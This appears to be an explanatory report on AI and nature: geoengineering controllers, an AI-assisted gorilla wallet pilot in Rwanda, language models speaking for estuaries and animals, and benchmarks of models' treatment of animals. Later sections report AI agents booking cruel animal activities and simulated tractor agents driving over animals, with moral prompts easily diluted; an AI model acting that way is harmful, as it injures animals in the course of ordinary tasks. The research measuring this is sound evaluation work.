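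Funding for ecological research has begun on a small scale. In February 2026, the Environmental Defense Fund announced nine one-year projects on how injections might affect ecosystems, farming and water. Researchers will study past eruptions and wildfires, which also put particles into the air. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £57 million to solar geoengineering research more broadly, including modelling, ethics and a few small outdoor experiments. In 2025, the start-up Stardust Solutions raised $60 million for outdoor experiments.

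### If the injections stop

The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If people injected particles for decades while still emitting carbon dioxide, and then suddenly stopped the injections, the warming that the particles had hidden would arrive rapidly. Researchers call this *termination shock*.

Because the particles are short-lived, people could stop safely if something went wrong early on, when the particles offset little warming. Supporters sometimes present this short life as a safety feature. Later, however, operators could stop safely only by reducing the injections slowly, which a war or a change of government might prevent.

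Trisos, Amatulli and colleagues, in *Potentially dangerous consequences for biodiversity of solar geoengineering implementation and termination*, estimated the danger to wildlife using *climate velocity*, the speed at which a species must move to stay in the same climate:

climate velocity = change in temperature per year ÷ change in temperature per kilometre

For example, if a place warms by 0.02°C a year and temperature falls by 0.01°C for each kilometre towards the pole, a species has to move 2 kilometres a year. If warming speeds up to 0.1°C a year, the species has to move 10 kilometres a year. Species on plains usually have to travel further than those on mountains, where a short climb brings cooler air.

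In their scenario, as The Wire describes it, people inject 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year from 2020 and stop suddenly in 2070. The climate would then move faster than the average dispersal speed of 93 percent of mammal species in the Americas, according to SESYNC's *Geoengineering Could Have Animals Running for Their Lives*. This estimate assumes a sudden stop, and Trisos cautioned that such an abrupt start and stop may be unlikely.

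In the same research, starting quickly also warmed the tropical Pacific in an El Niño-like pattern, which could bring drought and forest fires to the Amazon and Southeast Asia, according to the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Geoengineering and Biodiversity*. This makes it more worrying that Quan's agent learned to start strongly. That agent's training runs also ended after 30 years with injections still under way, so its reward never included the consequences of stopping. Trisos, who wrote the Forum's article, notes that the cooling itself could help coral reefs and other ecosystems threatened by heat.

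### Who would choose the target

A controller needs a target climate, and there are several reasonable choices. SAPEA's *Solar radiation modification* (2024), an evidence review for the European Commission, lists holding the present temperature, slowing warming, limiting a temporary peak in temperature, and cooling a single region such as the Arctic or the Great Barrier Reef. Each would help different species. Slowing warming helps species that can move but need time. Holding the temperature matters more for species with nowhere to go.

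Choosing a past climate as a reference raises the same problem as choosing a baseline for a forest. Brody and colleagues used the average climate of 2008 to 2027. Returning to that climate in 2060 would reverse decades of warming to which some species had already adjusted.

More than one group might also try to control the climate. Määttänen and colleagues gave each of two actors a controller in a very simple model that divides the world into two hemispheres. Each actor responded only to the climate, without seeing the other's injections, and could inject only a limited amount.

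| What the actors did | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| One actor cooled the north, injecting at 15° north | The north reached its target, but Indian monsoon rain fell by 7% |
| Each actor cooled its own hemisphere | Both reached their targets, and the monsoon was unchanged |
| Both cooled the whole globe from the equator | They reached the target, but monsoon rain fell by 2.2% |
| One cooled the north, and the other later injected in the south to restore the monsoon | Both reached their targets, and the south cooled as well |
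| Both cooled the globe but took turns stopping for ten years | Global temperature stayed about 1°C above the target |

The fourth case went well for both actors, but neither had chosen a temperature for the southern hemisphere. The climate for everything living there was a side effect of a dispute about the north and the monsoon.

In another run, one actor stopped for 20 years and the other increased its injections to the maximum. Temperatures rose only about 0.5°C above the target, so a second actor can soften a termination shock. But when the first actor returned, it could inject less than before because the second was still doing most of the injecting. Real governments would communicate and probably bargain, so these runs should be read as examples of what can go wrong. They still show that good controllers do not produce a good outcome when the actors using them keep stopping or want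 different climates.

Many people object to any deployment, whatever the algorithm. SAPEA describes the fear that a cheap way to cool the planet would weaken efforts to cut emissions, which economists call *moral hazard*. It also reports doubts that governments could manage injections fairly for as long as the injections would need to continue. Poulin adds that nearly all research and governance takes place in the Global North, and that no workable proposal gives poorer countries decision-making power. In 2024, Harvard researchers abandoned a planned experiment after Indigenous groups and environmental organisations opposed a test flight over Sweden.

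The governance objection is very hard to answer because a better reward function could protect the rainforests from a badly chosen temperature target, but it could not keep governments cooperating for a century. The evidence for moral hazard is less clear, because the effect depends on how politicians and voters would respond to a technology that nobody has used.

Supporters of research reply that emissions are not falling fast enough and that heat is already damaging ecosystems. The low cost is also a reason to do research. Poulin cites estimates from $500 million a decade to $2.5 billion a year, which many governments could afford. If one of them might act alone, others have good reason to learn what would happen. Opponents answer that research can build momentum towards deployment, although SAPEA notes that it can also make people more reluctant to deploy or rule out bad methods.

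Research is easier to justify when it doesn't involve injecting anything into the atmosphere. Biologists can study how forests responded to past volcanic eruptions, and modellers can check how existing plans would affect species. This work would help people who want to reject geoengineering as much as those who want to use it. Outdoor tests of injection equipment are harder to justify while so little is known about the ecological effects, because they bring deployment closer without showing what those effects would be.

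## Mountain gorillas with digital wallets in Rwanda

The systems described so far all spend people's money. Interspecies money is a proposal to let wild animals, trees and other living things hold money of their own, which trustees and software would spend on protecting them. The idea comes from Jonathan Ledgard, a novelist and former Africa correspondent for The Economist. In August 2024 his organisation, Tehanu, tried it with a family of mountain gorillas in Rwanda's Volcanoes National Park.

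### The bank that Ledgard proposed

In *Interspecies Money*, Ledgard (2021) argued that markets drive extinctions because most wild animals have no price until someone kills them and sells the parts. He proposed a Bank for Other Species, owned by the world's central banks, which would issue a digital currency called the life mark. Each animal or group would have a "digital twin", an online identity that would legally hold its money. People and software acting as its proxies would work out its simple preferences and spend the money on meeting them.

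His main example was the Nubian giraffe, with only about 2,100 left. A giraffe identified by its face, gait and markings might hold the equivalent of $32,000. It could pay herders to move their cattle away, villagers to plant trees and maintain water holes, and vets to treat it. It would also pay for phones and sensors, because the first service any animal bought would be "to be known". The data would show whether the giraffe was getting what it paid for. Giraffes could also own shares in local shops and solar arrays, so that their wealth grew with the economy.

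Ledgard expected the bank to open before 2024 and to attract large sums from governments and investors from 2025, but that did not happen. In November 2024, Gilman and Rusagara (2024) were still calling for such a bank in an article that Brookings also published as *Interspecies money is here*.

### What happened in the park

The pilot began with 19 gorillas, and three more were born during the study, according to *Gorillas with Digital Wallets?* (2025) by Adastra, the technology company that built the AI system for Tehanu. Two team members told Finextra, in *Creating green jobs through biodiversity conservation*, that the team chose mountain gorillas partly because Ledgard already had contacts in Rwanda and partly because scientists have studied the animals thoroughly.

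The fullest account is by Callesen (2026), in *What gorillas with digital wallets can teach us about financing nature*. Adding details from Adastra's *Tehanu Uses Generative AI to Redefine Conservation and Species Protection* (2025), the process went like this:

1. A network of 73 motion-activated cameras photographed the gorillas. Software told them apart mainly by the patterns on their noses, and rangers' records from past decades helped to confirm who was who.
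2. Tehanu gave each gorilla a digital wallet loaded with Rwandan francs. A blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter afterwards, kept track of the payments.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, processed hundreds of scientific studies and field records and ranked what mountain gorillas need. The team checked the results in interviews with rangers, vets and local people.
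4. Rangers and other local people did jobs that met those needs, such as removing snares. The project logged and reviewed each job.
5. A human trustee authorised the payment, which reached the worker's phone through the MTN mobile money network.

The accounts differ on how payments were made. Adastra says verified work "automatically triggered" them, while ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts* describes an AI that spends the money itself. The software may have sent payments automatically once the trustee had approved them.

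If Callesen is right about the trustee, the model only ranked needs. People chose the gorillas, checked the ranking, reviewed the work and released the money. The model therefore had less control over what happened than a Felixer, which sprays poison on a cat without waiting for a person's approval.

### Where the numbers come from

Almost all the published figures come from Tehanu and its suppliers.

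Adastra reports that the recognition software identified individual gorillas with 93 percent accuracy, but does not describe the test. If the test photographs came from the same encounters as the training photographs, the light and background would match, and the software could score well without having learned much about the gorillas' faces. *GorillaWatch* (2025), which presents a system for recognising wild western lowland gorillas, treats recognition across separate encounters as the hard case. Standard methods for grouping the images split the gorillas into far too many individuals until the researchers added rules, for example that two gorillas seen at the same moment must be different animals.

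In a wallet scheme, that kind of error would open several accounts for one gorilla. The risk is small in a family of about 20 that rangers know well, but serious in a forest full of unfamiliar animals. It is also unclear why the scheme needs to recognise individuals. Removing a snare protects whichever gorilla would have stepped in it, so it hardly matters whose wallet pays. Tosca Tindall, a co-founder of Tehanu, told Finextra that the team was still deciding whether to work with individuals, species or whole landscapes.

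The model analysed the behavioural data in 13 minutes, while human experts took 24 hours, according to Adastra. The speed is of little practical use here because mountain gorillas' needs change slowly, so a ranking that took experts three working days would stay useful for years. Speed would matter more if Tehanu extended the scheme to hundreds of species.

Gilman and Rusagara report that Tehanu valued Rwanda's gorillas at nearly $1.4 billion, while Callesen reports a Tehanu estimate of roughly $1.55 billion, or $3.55 million for each of about 440 gorillas. Both sources describe the total as about 10 percent of Rwanda's GDP. Accounts differ more on what the value represents. Adastra attributes it mainly to tourism, Finextra's *Tehanu completes world's first interspecies money transfer* attributes it to the gorillas' ecological importance, and Callesen lists "aesthetic, hedging, impact and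 economic value".

The comparison with GDP is also misleading if, as seems likely, the valuation treats the gorillas as an asset, because GDP measures what a country produces in one year. An asset worth $1.55 billion that returned 5 percent a year would bring in about $78 million, or half a percent of GDP. The wallets held far less than either sum, and ExplorersWeb reports that the pilot filled them by redirecting existing conservation funding.

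### Whether the gorillas expressed preferences

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business and another supplier to the project, describes the pilot as the first digital financial transactions "by a non-human species". Gilman and Rusagara write that interspecies money lets gorillas "express simple preferences". The announcement of Ledgard's talk *Money as Memory* (2025) refers more carefully to payments in line with "AI-inferred gorilla interests". Whether the gorillas expressed anything depends on the kind of evidence behind the payments.

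*Observed choice* is the most direct evidence. In November 2025, a five-year-old gorilla called Umusingi got caught in a rope snare. Gorilla Doctors' *Keeping Tulambule Healthy* includes a vet's report that Umusingi and other members of his family chewed through the rope. That behaviour is hard to explain unless they wanted him free. Experimenters can also offer apes choices. alfredohs's *No Monkey Business* summarises studies in which apes weighed risky gambles, treated tokens as symbols for absent things and rejected a bad deal. However, no group of nonhuman primates has kept tokens circulating as money. The published accounts of the Rwandan pilot do not describe anyone offering the gorillas a choice between services.

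An *inferred need* is a conclusion about what would be good for an animal. If snares maim gorillas, removing them helps even a gorilla that has never seen one. Such inferences can be very reliable, but a need is different from a preference. Adastra reports that the model identified security and digestive health as priorities that experts had underestimated. A gorilla can prefer one plant to another, but it cannot prefer "digestive health", and it might well choose food that upsets its stomach. A trustee would then have to decide whether to serve the gorilla's preference or its health.

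*Expert opinion* is what scientists, vets and rangers believe gorillas need. The model's ranking depends heavily on it because the model worked largely from experts' writing. A need might rank highly because it is easy to study or because research on it was well funded. This makes it hard to accept Adastra's claim that the model found the gorillas' true priorities "more accurately than scientists" because it lacked human bias.

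That claim also needs a standard of accuracy that is independent of both the model and the scientists. If the experts rank food first and the model ranks security first, the disagreement does not show which is right. Adastra mentions only a comparison with expert assessments, which could show whether the model agreed with the experts but not whether it was more accurate.

Researchers could test the model in ways that it might fail:

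- They could give it records up to a certain date and ask it to predict where a gorilla family will feed next month, or which disturbances will make it move. The model would have to do better than a simple guess that the family will repeat last year's movements.
- They could remove half the studies at random and run the analysis again. If the ranking changed a lot, it would reflect the reading list more than the gorillas.
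- They could pay for the model's top priorities near some families and the experts' top priorities near others, then compare injuries, illness and infant survival over several years.

The last test is the most informative, but a single family is far too small for it. If a family of 19 averaged one snare injury a year, and the injuries happened at random, it would have about a 37 percent chance of a year without any, so one such year after the wallets arrived would be weak evidence that they helped.

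Callesen, Adastra and AWS describe no such tests, and they do not report whether the gorillas' health, safety or numbers changed. No independent evaluation appears to be public. The pilot is good evidence that Tehanu could connect an animal's digital identity to a payment for conservation work, but it is unknown whether the gorillas are better off.

In Feinberg's terms, the gorillas were the passive principals of a trustee, who needs no instructions from them. The scheme's supporters claim that the gorillas express preferences, but the scheme does not depend on this claim and would be easier to defend without it.

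### Income for the neighbours

The best argument for the wallets is that paying local people for specific work gives them a direct reason to want gorillas nearby. As Callesen points out, people who live beside wildlife lose crops and livestock to it, while the benefits they get in return are uncertain. Mobile money can reach people who have no bank account, and the blockchain record lets donors trace what they paid for.

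However, Rwanda already shares some of its gorilla income with villages near the park. The government began spending 5 percent of the park's tourism revenue on them in 2005 and later doubled the share, according to The Hindu's *Mountain gorillas in Africa rebound thanks to careful interventions*. By 2019, about $2 million had gone into village projects such as schools and clinics. Taipei Times (2019) reported that ticket sales also covered operating costs. The rangers who found Umusingi called vets whose organisation already treats wild gorillas.

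The wallets would add payments to individuals, and possibly savings. Conservation income fell sharply when the pandemic stopped travel, and a wallet with a large balance could have kept paying local workers. An ordinary reserve fund could do the same, but politicians might find it more awkward to take money publicly held in a gorilla's name.

Paying for each task can reward people for creating the problem they are paid to fix. If a wallet paid $5 for every snare removed and a snare cost $1 to make, anyone could earn $4 by setting a snare and "finding" it. The number of snares removed, a proxy for the gorillas' safety, would then rise while the forest became more dangerous. The project could instead pay people when random checks find no snares in their area, but then they would lose income because of poachers they had never met. Ledgard anticipated that a community might hold a rare species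 hostage for higher payments, and he hoped that game theory, the mathematics of strategic behaviour, would help designers prevent this.

Small payments also don't cover land, the most expensive thing gorillas need. By March 2026, a programme led by the African Wildlife Foundation with the Rwanda Development Board had acquired more than 145 hectares through negotiated agreements with residents. Some of this land will enlarge the park, and some is for relocation sites. If the gorillas' wallets ever held large sums, their trustees could become buyers in such negotiations, dealing with farmers who have far less money.

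Ledgard expected people to object that poor families' prospects should not depend on how well they protect other species. He answered that the fates of endangered animals and very poor people are linked. This is often true, but it does not help a family living where there is nothing rare to protect. He also wrote that communities judged "too insecure, negligent, or untrustworthy" would be passed over, which could exclude some of the people who most need the income.

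### Who controls the wallet

A gorilla's wallet belongs to the gorilla only in the sense that a trustee spends the money for the gorilla's benefit. Gilman and Rusagara write that Tehanu acted as trustee. The same organisation therefore built the system, interpreted the gorillas' interests, released the money and publicised the results. The gorillas could not object or appoint a different trustee.

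This arrangement is understandable in a small trial but would be unacceptable for a fund worth millions. In Brookings' version of the article, the things a gorilla might "request" through its trustee include mobile phones and sensors. Better data may well help gorillas, but a company that builds digital platforms has its own reasons to want it, so whoever decides that a gorilla needs monitoring should not also profit from it.

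Gilman and Rusagara call for a robust way to select trustees and for safeguards on how they behave. At a minimum, that would require a separate body that can inspect the accounts and dismiss the trustee. Guardianship law offers some models. Their support for the scheme is not independent. Rusagara was a minister of state in the Rwandan government, which worked with Tehanu on the pilot, and Brookings' *Appendix 2024 17 Rooms Flagship Participants* (2025) lists Ledgard in the working group that she and Gilman led.

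Another objection is that wallets will go to animals that people already like. Mountain gorillas attract tourists, and their population in Rwanda is growing by 3 percent a year. Ledgard acknowledged that conservation spending favours charismatic animals. He cited an Australian study in which the share of land species protected rose from 6 to 46 percent when planners chose species whose survival helps many others. But a language model that learns about animals from published research will have the most material on popular species, and might have almost none on an obscure beetle.

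Ledgard designed the life mark for wildlife, so it excludes domestic animals. In his example, a giraffe could pay to use a water hole ahead of cattle and goats, which would have no money. A follower of Singer would point out that a goat's thirst matters as much as a giraffe's.

Some critics object to putting a price on nature. ExplorersWeb questions whether the pursuit of economic growth can repair the damage it caused. Gilman and Rusagara reply that people already make money from nature, and that other species' interests are being pushed aside. They are right that refusing to name a price does not protect a forest. A price can show a finance ministry how much the country would lose if its gorillas disappeared. But it is a poor limit on what people may do, because someone can outbid it. If the gorillas are worth $1.55 billion, a mine worth $2 billion appears to justify losing them. Ledgard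 himself wrote that the case for protecting other species cannot rest on economics, and appealed to ethics and beauty as well.

### The scheme in 2026

In March 2025, nocash.ro's *Animal Hackers* reported that Tehanu intended to extend the trial across Rwanda the following year. Brookings described plans to include elephants in India and ancient beech trees in Romania, and the working group discussed reaching 100 species by 2030.

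There is no public sign that the national expansion has happened. IUCN's *Visit a Future in which Nonhuman Species Participate in the Global Economy* (2025) describes a session Tehanu ran in October 2025 that imagined the economy of 2100. The session's real example was still the "proof-of-concept transaction" of 2024. In April 2026, Callesen described the work as an early-stage pilot and wrote that existing schemes of this general kind remain small.

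### A forest that owns itself

An older proposal, made in 2016 by Paul Seidler, Paul Kolling and Max Hampshire, would remove the trustee. Their project, terra0, is a forest that would own itself through a program on a blockchain. The program would use aerial or satellite images to estimate how many trees loggers could cut without shrinking the forest, then sell licences to cut them. The income would repay the people who had provided the land, until the forest owned itself outright.

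Anyone could read terra0's rules in advance, whereas nobody can fully inspect how a language model ranks a gorilla's needs. A fixed program would also make it harder for a trustee to divert the money. But Rwanda's trustee could refuse a payment that looked wrong, while terra0's program would keep selling licences after a storm or beetle outbreak if its images didn't show the damage. The forest would also have to fund itself by selling its own trees, which is close to the situation Ledgard wanted to end for wild animals.

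## Language models that speak for rivers, estuaries and animals

In Rwanda, a language model ranked what gorillas need, and people decided what to pay for. Other designers have the model answer as an estuary, a koala or a museum specimen, hoping that people who talk to it will treat the real one differently.

### The Tagus Estuary experiment

In *Exploring a biocentric LLM-based assistant in environmental decision-making*, Felix, Correia and Pedroso-Roussado (2026) built an assistant to represent the Tagus estuary at Lisbon. They trained a language model on ecological data about the estuary and instructed it to take a *biocentric* perspective. *Can AI Speak for Nature?*, from the researchers' institute, ITI, explains this as putting ecological concerns ahead of exclusively human priorities. Paul Taylor's biocentrism gave moral standing to individual living things. It is less clear whose interests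 the assistant represents, because an estuary includes both the wading birds and the shellfish they eat.

According to the Interactive Technologies Institute's *Rudolfo V. Marques Félix*, Félix's master's research explored using ChatGPT for communication between people and nonhuman entities. It drew inspiration from Zoöp, a scheme in which an organisation appoints a person to speak for nonhuman life.

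Felix and colleagues asked participants to choose a site for a new university campus in a fictional planning scenario. Some took advice from the biocentric assistant and others from an anthropocentric one. The two groups' decisions did not differ significantly, but people who had used the biocentric assistant reflected more on environmental impacts and trade-offs when they justified their choice.

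A real effect can still produce a result that isn't statistically significant. Suppose 30 people used each assistant, and the biocentric one truly raised the share choosing the greener site from 50 to 65 percent. Researchers would detect that difference only about one time in five.

Participants may have given more environmental reasons simply because they had just read about wading birds. Part of the gap may also come from the other assistant, which put people first and may have steered its participants away from the environment. A group with no assistant would help to separate these effects, as would asking everyone for their reasons again a week later.

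Greener reasons could help a real estuary if somebody acts on them. If a planning authority records its concern for the mudflats, opponents can hold it to that concern. But a developer who was going to build there anyway also gets a more thoughtful case for building. Participants in the experiment could favour the estuary without giving anything up, since nobody was going to build the campus. If they were hard for the assistant to persuade, a real planning committee would probably be harder.

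### Museum specimens and dam permits

Visitors to some museums and botanic gardens can scan a code beside a specimen and start a conversation with it. Nature Perspectives, an organisation founded by the wildlife biologist Gal Zanir, makes these characters. According to Participedia's *Nature Perspectives*, which draws on an interview with Zanir, the designers start from a curated body of science and add whatever they can find about the individual specimen and its surroundings, so two ladybirds from different places or seasons would give different answers. They also steer each character away from stock ideas about its species, and the character tells visitors where scientists disagree.

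They also give each character desires and fears, so that visitors meet a distinct individual. Zanir regards these emotions as a bridge to empathy and does not suggest that animals feel as people do. But Nature Perspectives has also made characters for a rock and a particle of light. A particle of light has no desires under any theory of interests that philosophers have offered, yet the method can produce a character for it as readily as for a fox. Visitors can't tell from the conversation which fears came from research on the animal and which were added to make a good story. The organisation does not disclose all its data sources or its protocol, so outside scientists cannot easily check either.

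There is little evidence of its effects. Zanir describes a student project at Cambridge in which people who talked to a cockroach became less disgusted and more curious. Participedia found ongoing research and visitors' testimonials, but no completed evaluation showing lasting changes in behaviour or benefits to conservation. Nature Perspectives hopes to let people consult several species about a particular environmental decision, but has not yet done so.

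River campaigners in the western United States use a language model to help draft comments on real decisions. In September 2026, the group Save The World's Rivers submitted comments on a recreation and development project at Sweetwater Lake, Colorado. Claude helped draft the letter and the group then edited it, according to Wockner (2026) in *Protecting Waterways Across Colorado and the American Southwest*. The group planned to do the same for the proposed Wild Horse Reservoir, where the public had 30 days to respond to a 743-page application. Wockner estimates that Claude cuts a month's work with an expensive team of consultants to a few days.

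The group sends the letter in its own name, not the river's, so an agency that finds a mistake knows whom to ask. This is a considerable advantage over having a language model speak as an estuary. The group still has to check the draft, because a language model can misread a table or invent a reference, and checking against 743 pages uses up some of the time saved.

Wockner presents the practice partly as self-defence. He describes water districts using AI to write stronger permit applications, and agencies using it to read and summarise the public's comments. If he is right, an official may read only another model's one-paragraph summary of a letter that Claude helped to write. The campaigners' advantage in speed will also shrink as their opponents get faster. Even so, being able to read the whole application before the deadline helps a small group. His article appeared on the day comments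 on Sweetwater Lake closed, too early to show whether the letter changed anything.

### Where the voice comes from

A model that speaks for an estuary draws on its training text, its designers' instructions, and any documents or measurements the designers supply. People wrote most of the training text for human purposes. It may include excellent ecology, but it also includes a great deal about fishing, recipes and waterfront property. The supplied data can give the model information about a particular estuary, but they may be out of date or cover some animals, such as worms, much less thoroughly than others, such as birds.

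The model argues for whichever side it is instructed to represent. The Tagus researchers could produce an advocate for the estuary or for people, and either could write a persuasive paragraph about where to put a campus. Fluency is therefore no evidence of *fidelity*, meaning that what the model says matches what would be good for the estuary. Language models learn to produce plausible text, and they can write a false sentence about salt marsh as fluently as a true one.

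Researchers could test for fidelity by changing the facts given to the assistant. Its advice ought to change in ways that ecologists would endorse if the records showed that oxygen in the water had collapsed, but stay the same if only the estuary's name were changed. An assistant that failed these tests would be reciting general environmental sentiments. Even an assistant that passed would depend on a human decision about which state of the estuary to protect, as the forest's agent did.

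Design choices unrelated to ecology also affect whether people accept such a voice. Tran and colleagues showed fifteen researchers a talking koala and found that its American accent and conversational style made it sound like a generic chatbot. Participants found its delivery monotonous, like a lecture. They also hesitated to speak while it was answering, so it dominated discussions in which it was supposed to be one voice among several. That would be a serious fault at a planning meeting, where residents have limited time to talk to one another.

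One version gave the koala a visible body, shown through a headset. Seeing the koala near a road made distances and movement easier to grasp, but it stood "like a statue", and one participant worried about turning animals into "Disney characters". Some suggested that a ranger or narrator might speak about the koala instead.

Before they met the koala, the researchers had discussed how to represent another species without any device. Two groups chose the gum tree and proposed simulating fire and fuel, or showing people a landscape where the tree had disappeared. The third chose the platypus and preferred to tell the story of one animal's day. The tree groups' approach looks more useful for planning, because a fire officer can check a simulation of fuel against a real hillside. Tran and colleagues have begun another study with people who plan for such crises.

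### What older models wrote about animals and nature

If training text shapes the voice, a model's answers should show a leaning before anyone asks it to represent a river. In *A Multilingual Investigation of Anthropocentrism in GPT-4o*, Grasso and Locci looked for one in a model OpenAI has since superseded. They wrote 50 prompts in each of three languages, including "What are animals for?" and "the sea is...". Some prompts asked for a human-centred answer, some for a nature-centred one, and some specified neither. They ran each prompt ten times and counted how many words in the answers matched a glossary of 424 human-centred terms, such as "meat", "leather" and "tourism". The table shows matches as a percentage of the words left after removing very common ones.

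| Language | Human-centred prompts | Neutral prompts | Nature-centred prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 45.2 | 37.1 | 29.7 |
| Italian | 43.4 | 25.4 | 13.1 |
| German | 35.1 | 21.3 | 14.3 |

Grasso and Locci conclude that human-centred language is built into the model's default behaviour. They write that the neutral Italian answers were closer to the human-centred ones, but in their figures the neutral answers were closer to the nature-centred ones in all three languages, though only slightly in English.

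The method also tends to favour human-centred results, because the glossary came from phrases that were frequent in the human-centred answers, and "What are animals for?" invites a list of uses. A sentence condemning the leather trade would count towards the total as much as one advertising leather shoes. The German prompts asked for an "ecological" perspective, while the English and Italian ones asked for an "ecocentric" one, so results are not strictly comparable across the languages. The study does show that GPT-4o often described nature in terms of its uses without being instructed to, which is relevant to anyone who wants it to speak for a river.

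The Animal Harm Benchmark, or AnimalHarmBench, tested whether language models' answers were likely to lead to harm. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* describes the benchmark's 4,350 questions, of which 1,850 came from animal-related forums on Reddit and the rest combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 templates. Three language models judged whether each answer would raise the risk of harm to animals, lower it or make no clear difference.

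Answers were more protective of elephants and dolphins than of rodents, shrimps or sardines, and the most harmful answers concerned invertebrates that people use for food or materials, such as silkworms. The wording of the question also mattered a lot. Asking whether it was "okay" to experiment on an animal produced more harmful answers than asking whether it was "problematic". A model whose answers change with the phrasing in this way is a poor advocate, because the people it most needs to contradict will phrase the question to get the answer they want.

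Mistral-Large and two Gemini 1.5 models scored best, while GPT-4o-Mini and Llama 3.3 scored worst. Developers have since replaced all of these models. The ranking was never very reliable, because Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both judged and took the test.

Other studies compared models with people, and one of them points the other way. Jaung, in *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?*, repeated *choice experiments* from 21 countries with three older open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. In a choice experiment, people pick between packages that combine an environmental improvement with a cost, such as a larger forest and a higher tax. Economists usually fit a formula to the choices:

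appeal of a package = b × improvement + c × cost

The number c is normally negative, because people dislike paying. The implied willingness to pay for one unit of improvement is −b/c. If b is 0.6 and c is −0.03 per dollar, a person would pay $20.

The models' implied payments were higher than people's, and the gap was largest in Western countries. The models also put a high value on nature that people do not use. Jaung warns that advice based on such values could hurt small-scale fishers and farmers, who would bear the burden of strict protection. This risk is serious when a model trained mainly on text from rich countries is used to advise a poor one.

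But a model has no money to lose. If it responded to the forest exactly as a person does but gave less weight to the tax, c might shrink to −0.01, and the same formula would give $60. So a high figure can mean that the model gives more weight to the forest or less to the tax. A useful check would be whether the gap is just as large for goods unrelated to nature.

*Greener Than Humans?* (2026) asked 31 widely used models about the environment and compared their answers with survey data from the German population. A high score would be weak evidence of concern, because a model has even less at stake in a questionnaire than in a choice experiment, whereas a person who agrees that consumption should fall may have a car to give up.

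*Speciesism in AI* (2025) compared people and language models on dilemmas about which patient to save from a disease. Human participants favoured the human over the chimpanzee whatever their mental abilities, but five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee when it had the higher abilities. Nearly all the models also favoured the more able of two humans, much more strongly than people did. An AI advocate that ranked everyone by mental ability might give apes more weight, but it would be dangerous for people with severe mental disabilities.

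### What newer models did when given a task

A model can write kindly about animals and still harm them when carrying out a task. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, tested ten models as booking agents. In each scenario, a customer asked for an activity, such as an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, without mentioning animals. The model then searched a list of six to eight activities and bought tickets. The 13 scenarios included elephant rides, camel rides and marine parks. The researchers varied prices, ratings and the order of the list, which gave 156 scored bookings for each model.

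Choosing at random would have avoided the harmful activities 65 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7 percent of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so about 19 percent of the time.

Random choice is an odd standard for a travel agent, as Brazilek and colleagues partly acknowledge. They wrote the harmful option to be the closest match to the customer's request, so an agent that looked only for the best match would book the bullfight nearly every time and score close to zero. The results therefore show that most of the models, without necessarily preferring cruelty, give animals too little weight to override a good match, even when the customer would probably have been happy with flamenco.

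Averaged over the ten models, the agents avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but avoided camel rides in Morocco only 2 percent of the time and the marine park in Orlando only 1 percent, although dolphins and orcas suffer no less there. The models did better on activities whose welfare problems had received more publicity, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios. With so few scenarios this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that models are more likely to avoid harming an animal when people have already complained about its treatment. If so, they would be poor advocates for obscure species such as estuary worms.

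The researchers then changed the agents' employer to a travel company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. Every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94 percent. So the agents could recognise the harmful activities but mostly didn't act on that knowledge until the company's description gave them a reason to.

In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models drive tractors in a simulated harvest. When a pig or an opossum blocked the way, the model could drive over it without losing fuel or swerve, which usually used 2 units from a tank of about 200. A model lost 10 units for hitting a rock, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so misunderstanding the controls does not explain why models ran over animals.

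One briefing told the models that their score depended partly on their "morality", without defining it or mentioning animals. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over animals in 0.4 percent of its encounters with them and still brought in the best harvest. GPT-4o mini, a much older model, drove over them in 98.8 percent. When the researchers removed morality from the briefing, every model drove over at least 84 percent of the animals.

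Even the moral briefing was easy to weaken. Adding four bullet points about how the tractor worked raised the rate from 3 to 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4 to 39 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the increase. Real deployments are full of operating instructions, so this result is more worrying than the other for anyone who plans to protect wildlife with a sentence in a prompt.

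All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models were protecting the farmer's property, which would also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol swerved around hay bales. In earlier research that they cite, however, models were more willing to justify harm to farmed animals than to others, so what a model writes about animals is evidently a poor guide to how it treats them.

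The two tests also rank the models differently. Of the four models that took both, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the most concern for animals in the travel-booking test and the least in the farm test. A single score for concern for animals would therefore be misleading, and someone choosing a model to advise on an estuary would need to test it on estuary decisions.

### What developers' rules tell a model to do

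Anthropic's published constitution for how Claude should behave mentions the welfare of animals and all sentient beings, as Animal Ethics noted. This wording is closer to Singer's view than to Leopold's. It covers the birds and perhaps the fish of the Tagus, while the estuary itself would matter because of them and the people who live there.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) describes faithfulness as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. Harm minimisation and care could both extend to animals, but a system that starts from human intent will protect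 a river most reliably when someone wants it to.

Neither approach gives a nonhuman party anything like a client's authority. If a user asks for help torturing a dog, concern for harm is a strong reason to refuse, and hardly any legitimate human purpose weighs against it. A water utility that asks for help with a dam application is a harder case. The dam may kill fish, but the application is lawful, people need the water, and an agency will review the result. A mention of animal welfare in the model's instructions gives it a reason to consider the fish, but no way to decide how many fish a town's water supply is worth. The model could reasonably help with the application and describe the damage honestly, including damage the utility had not asked about.

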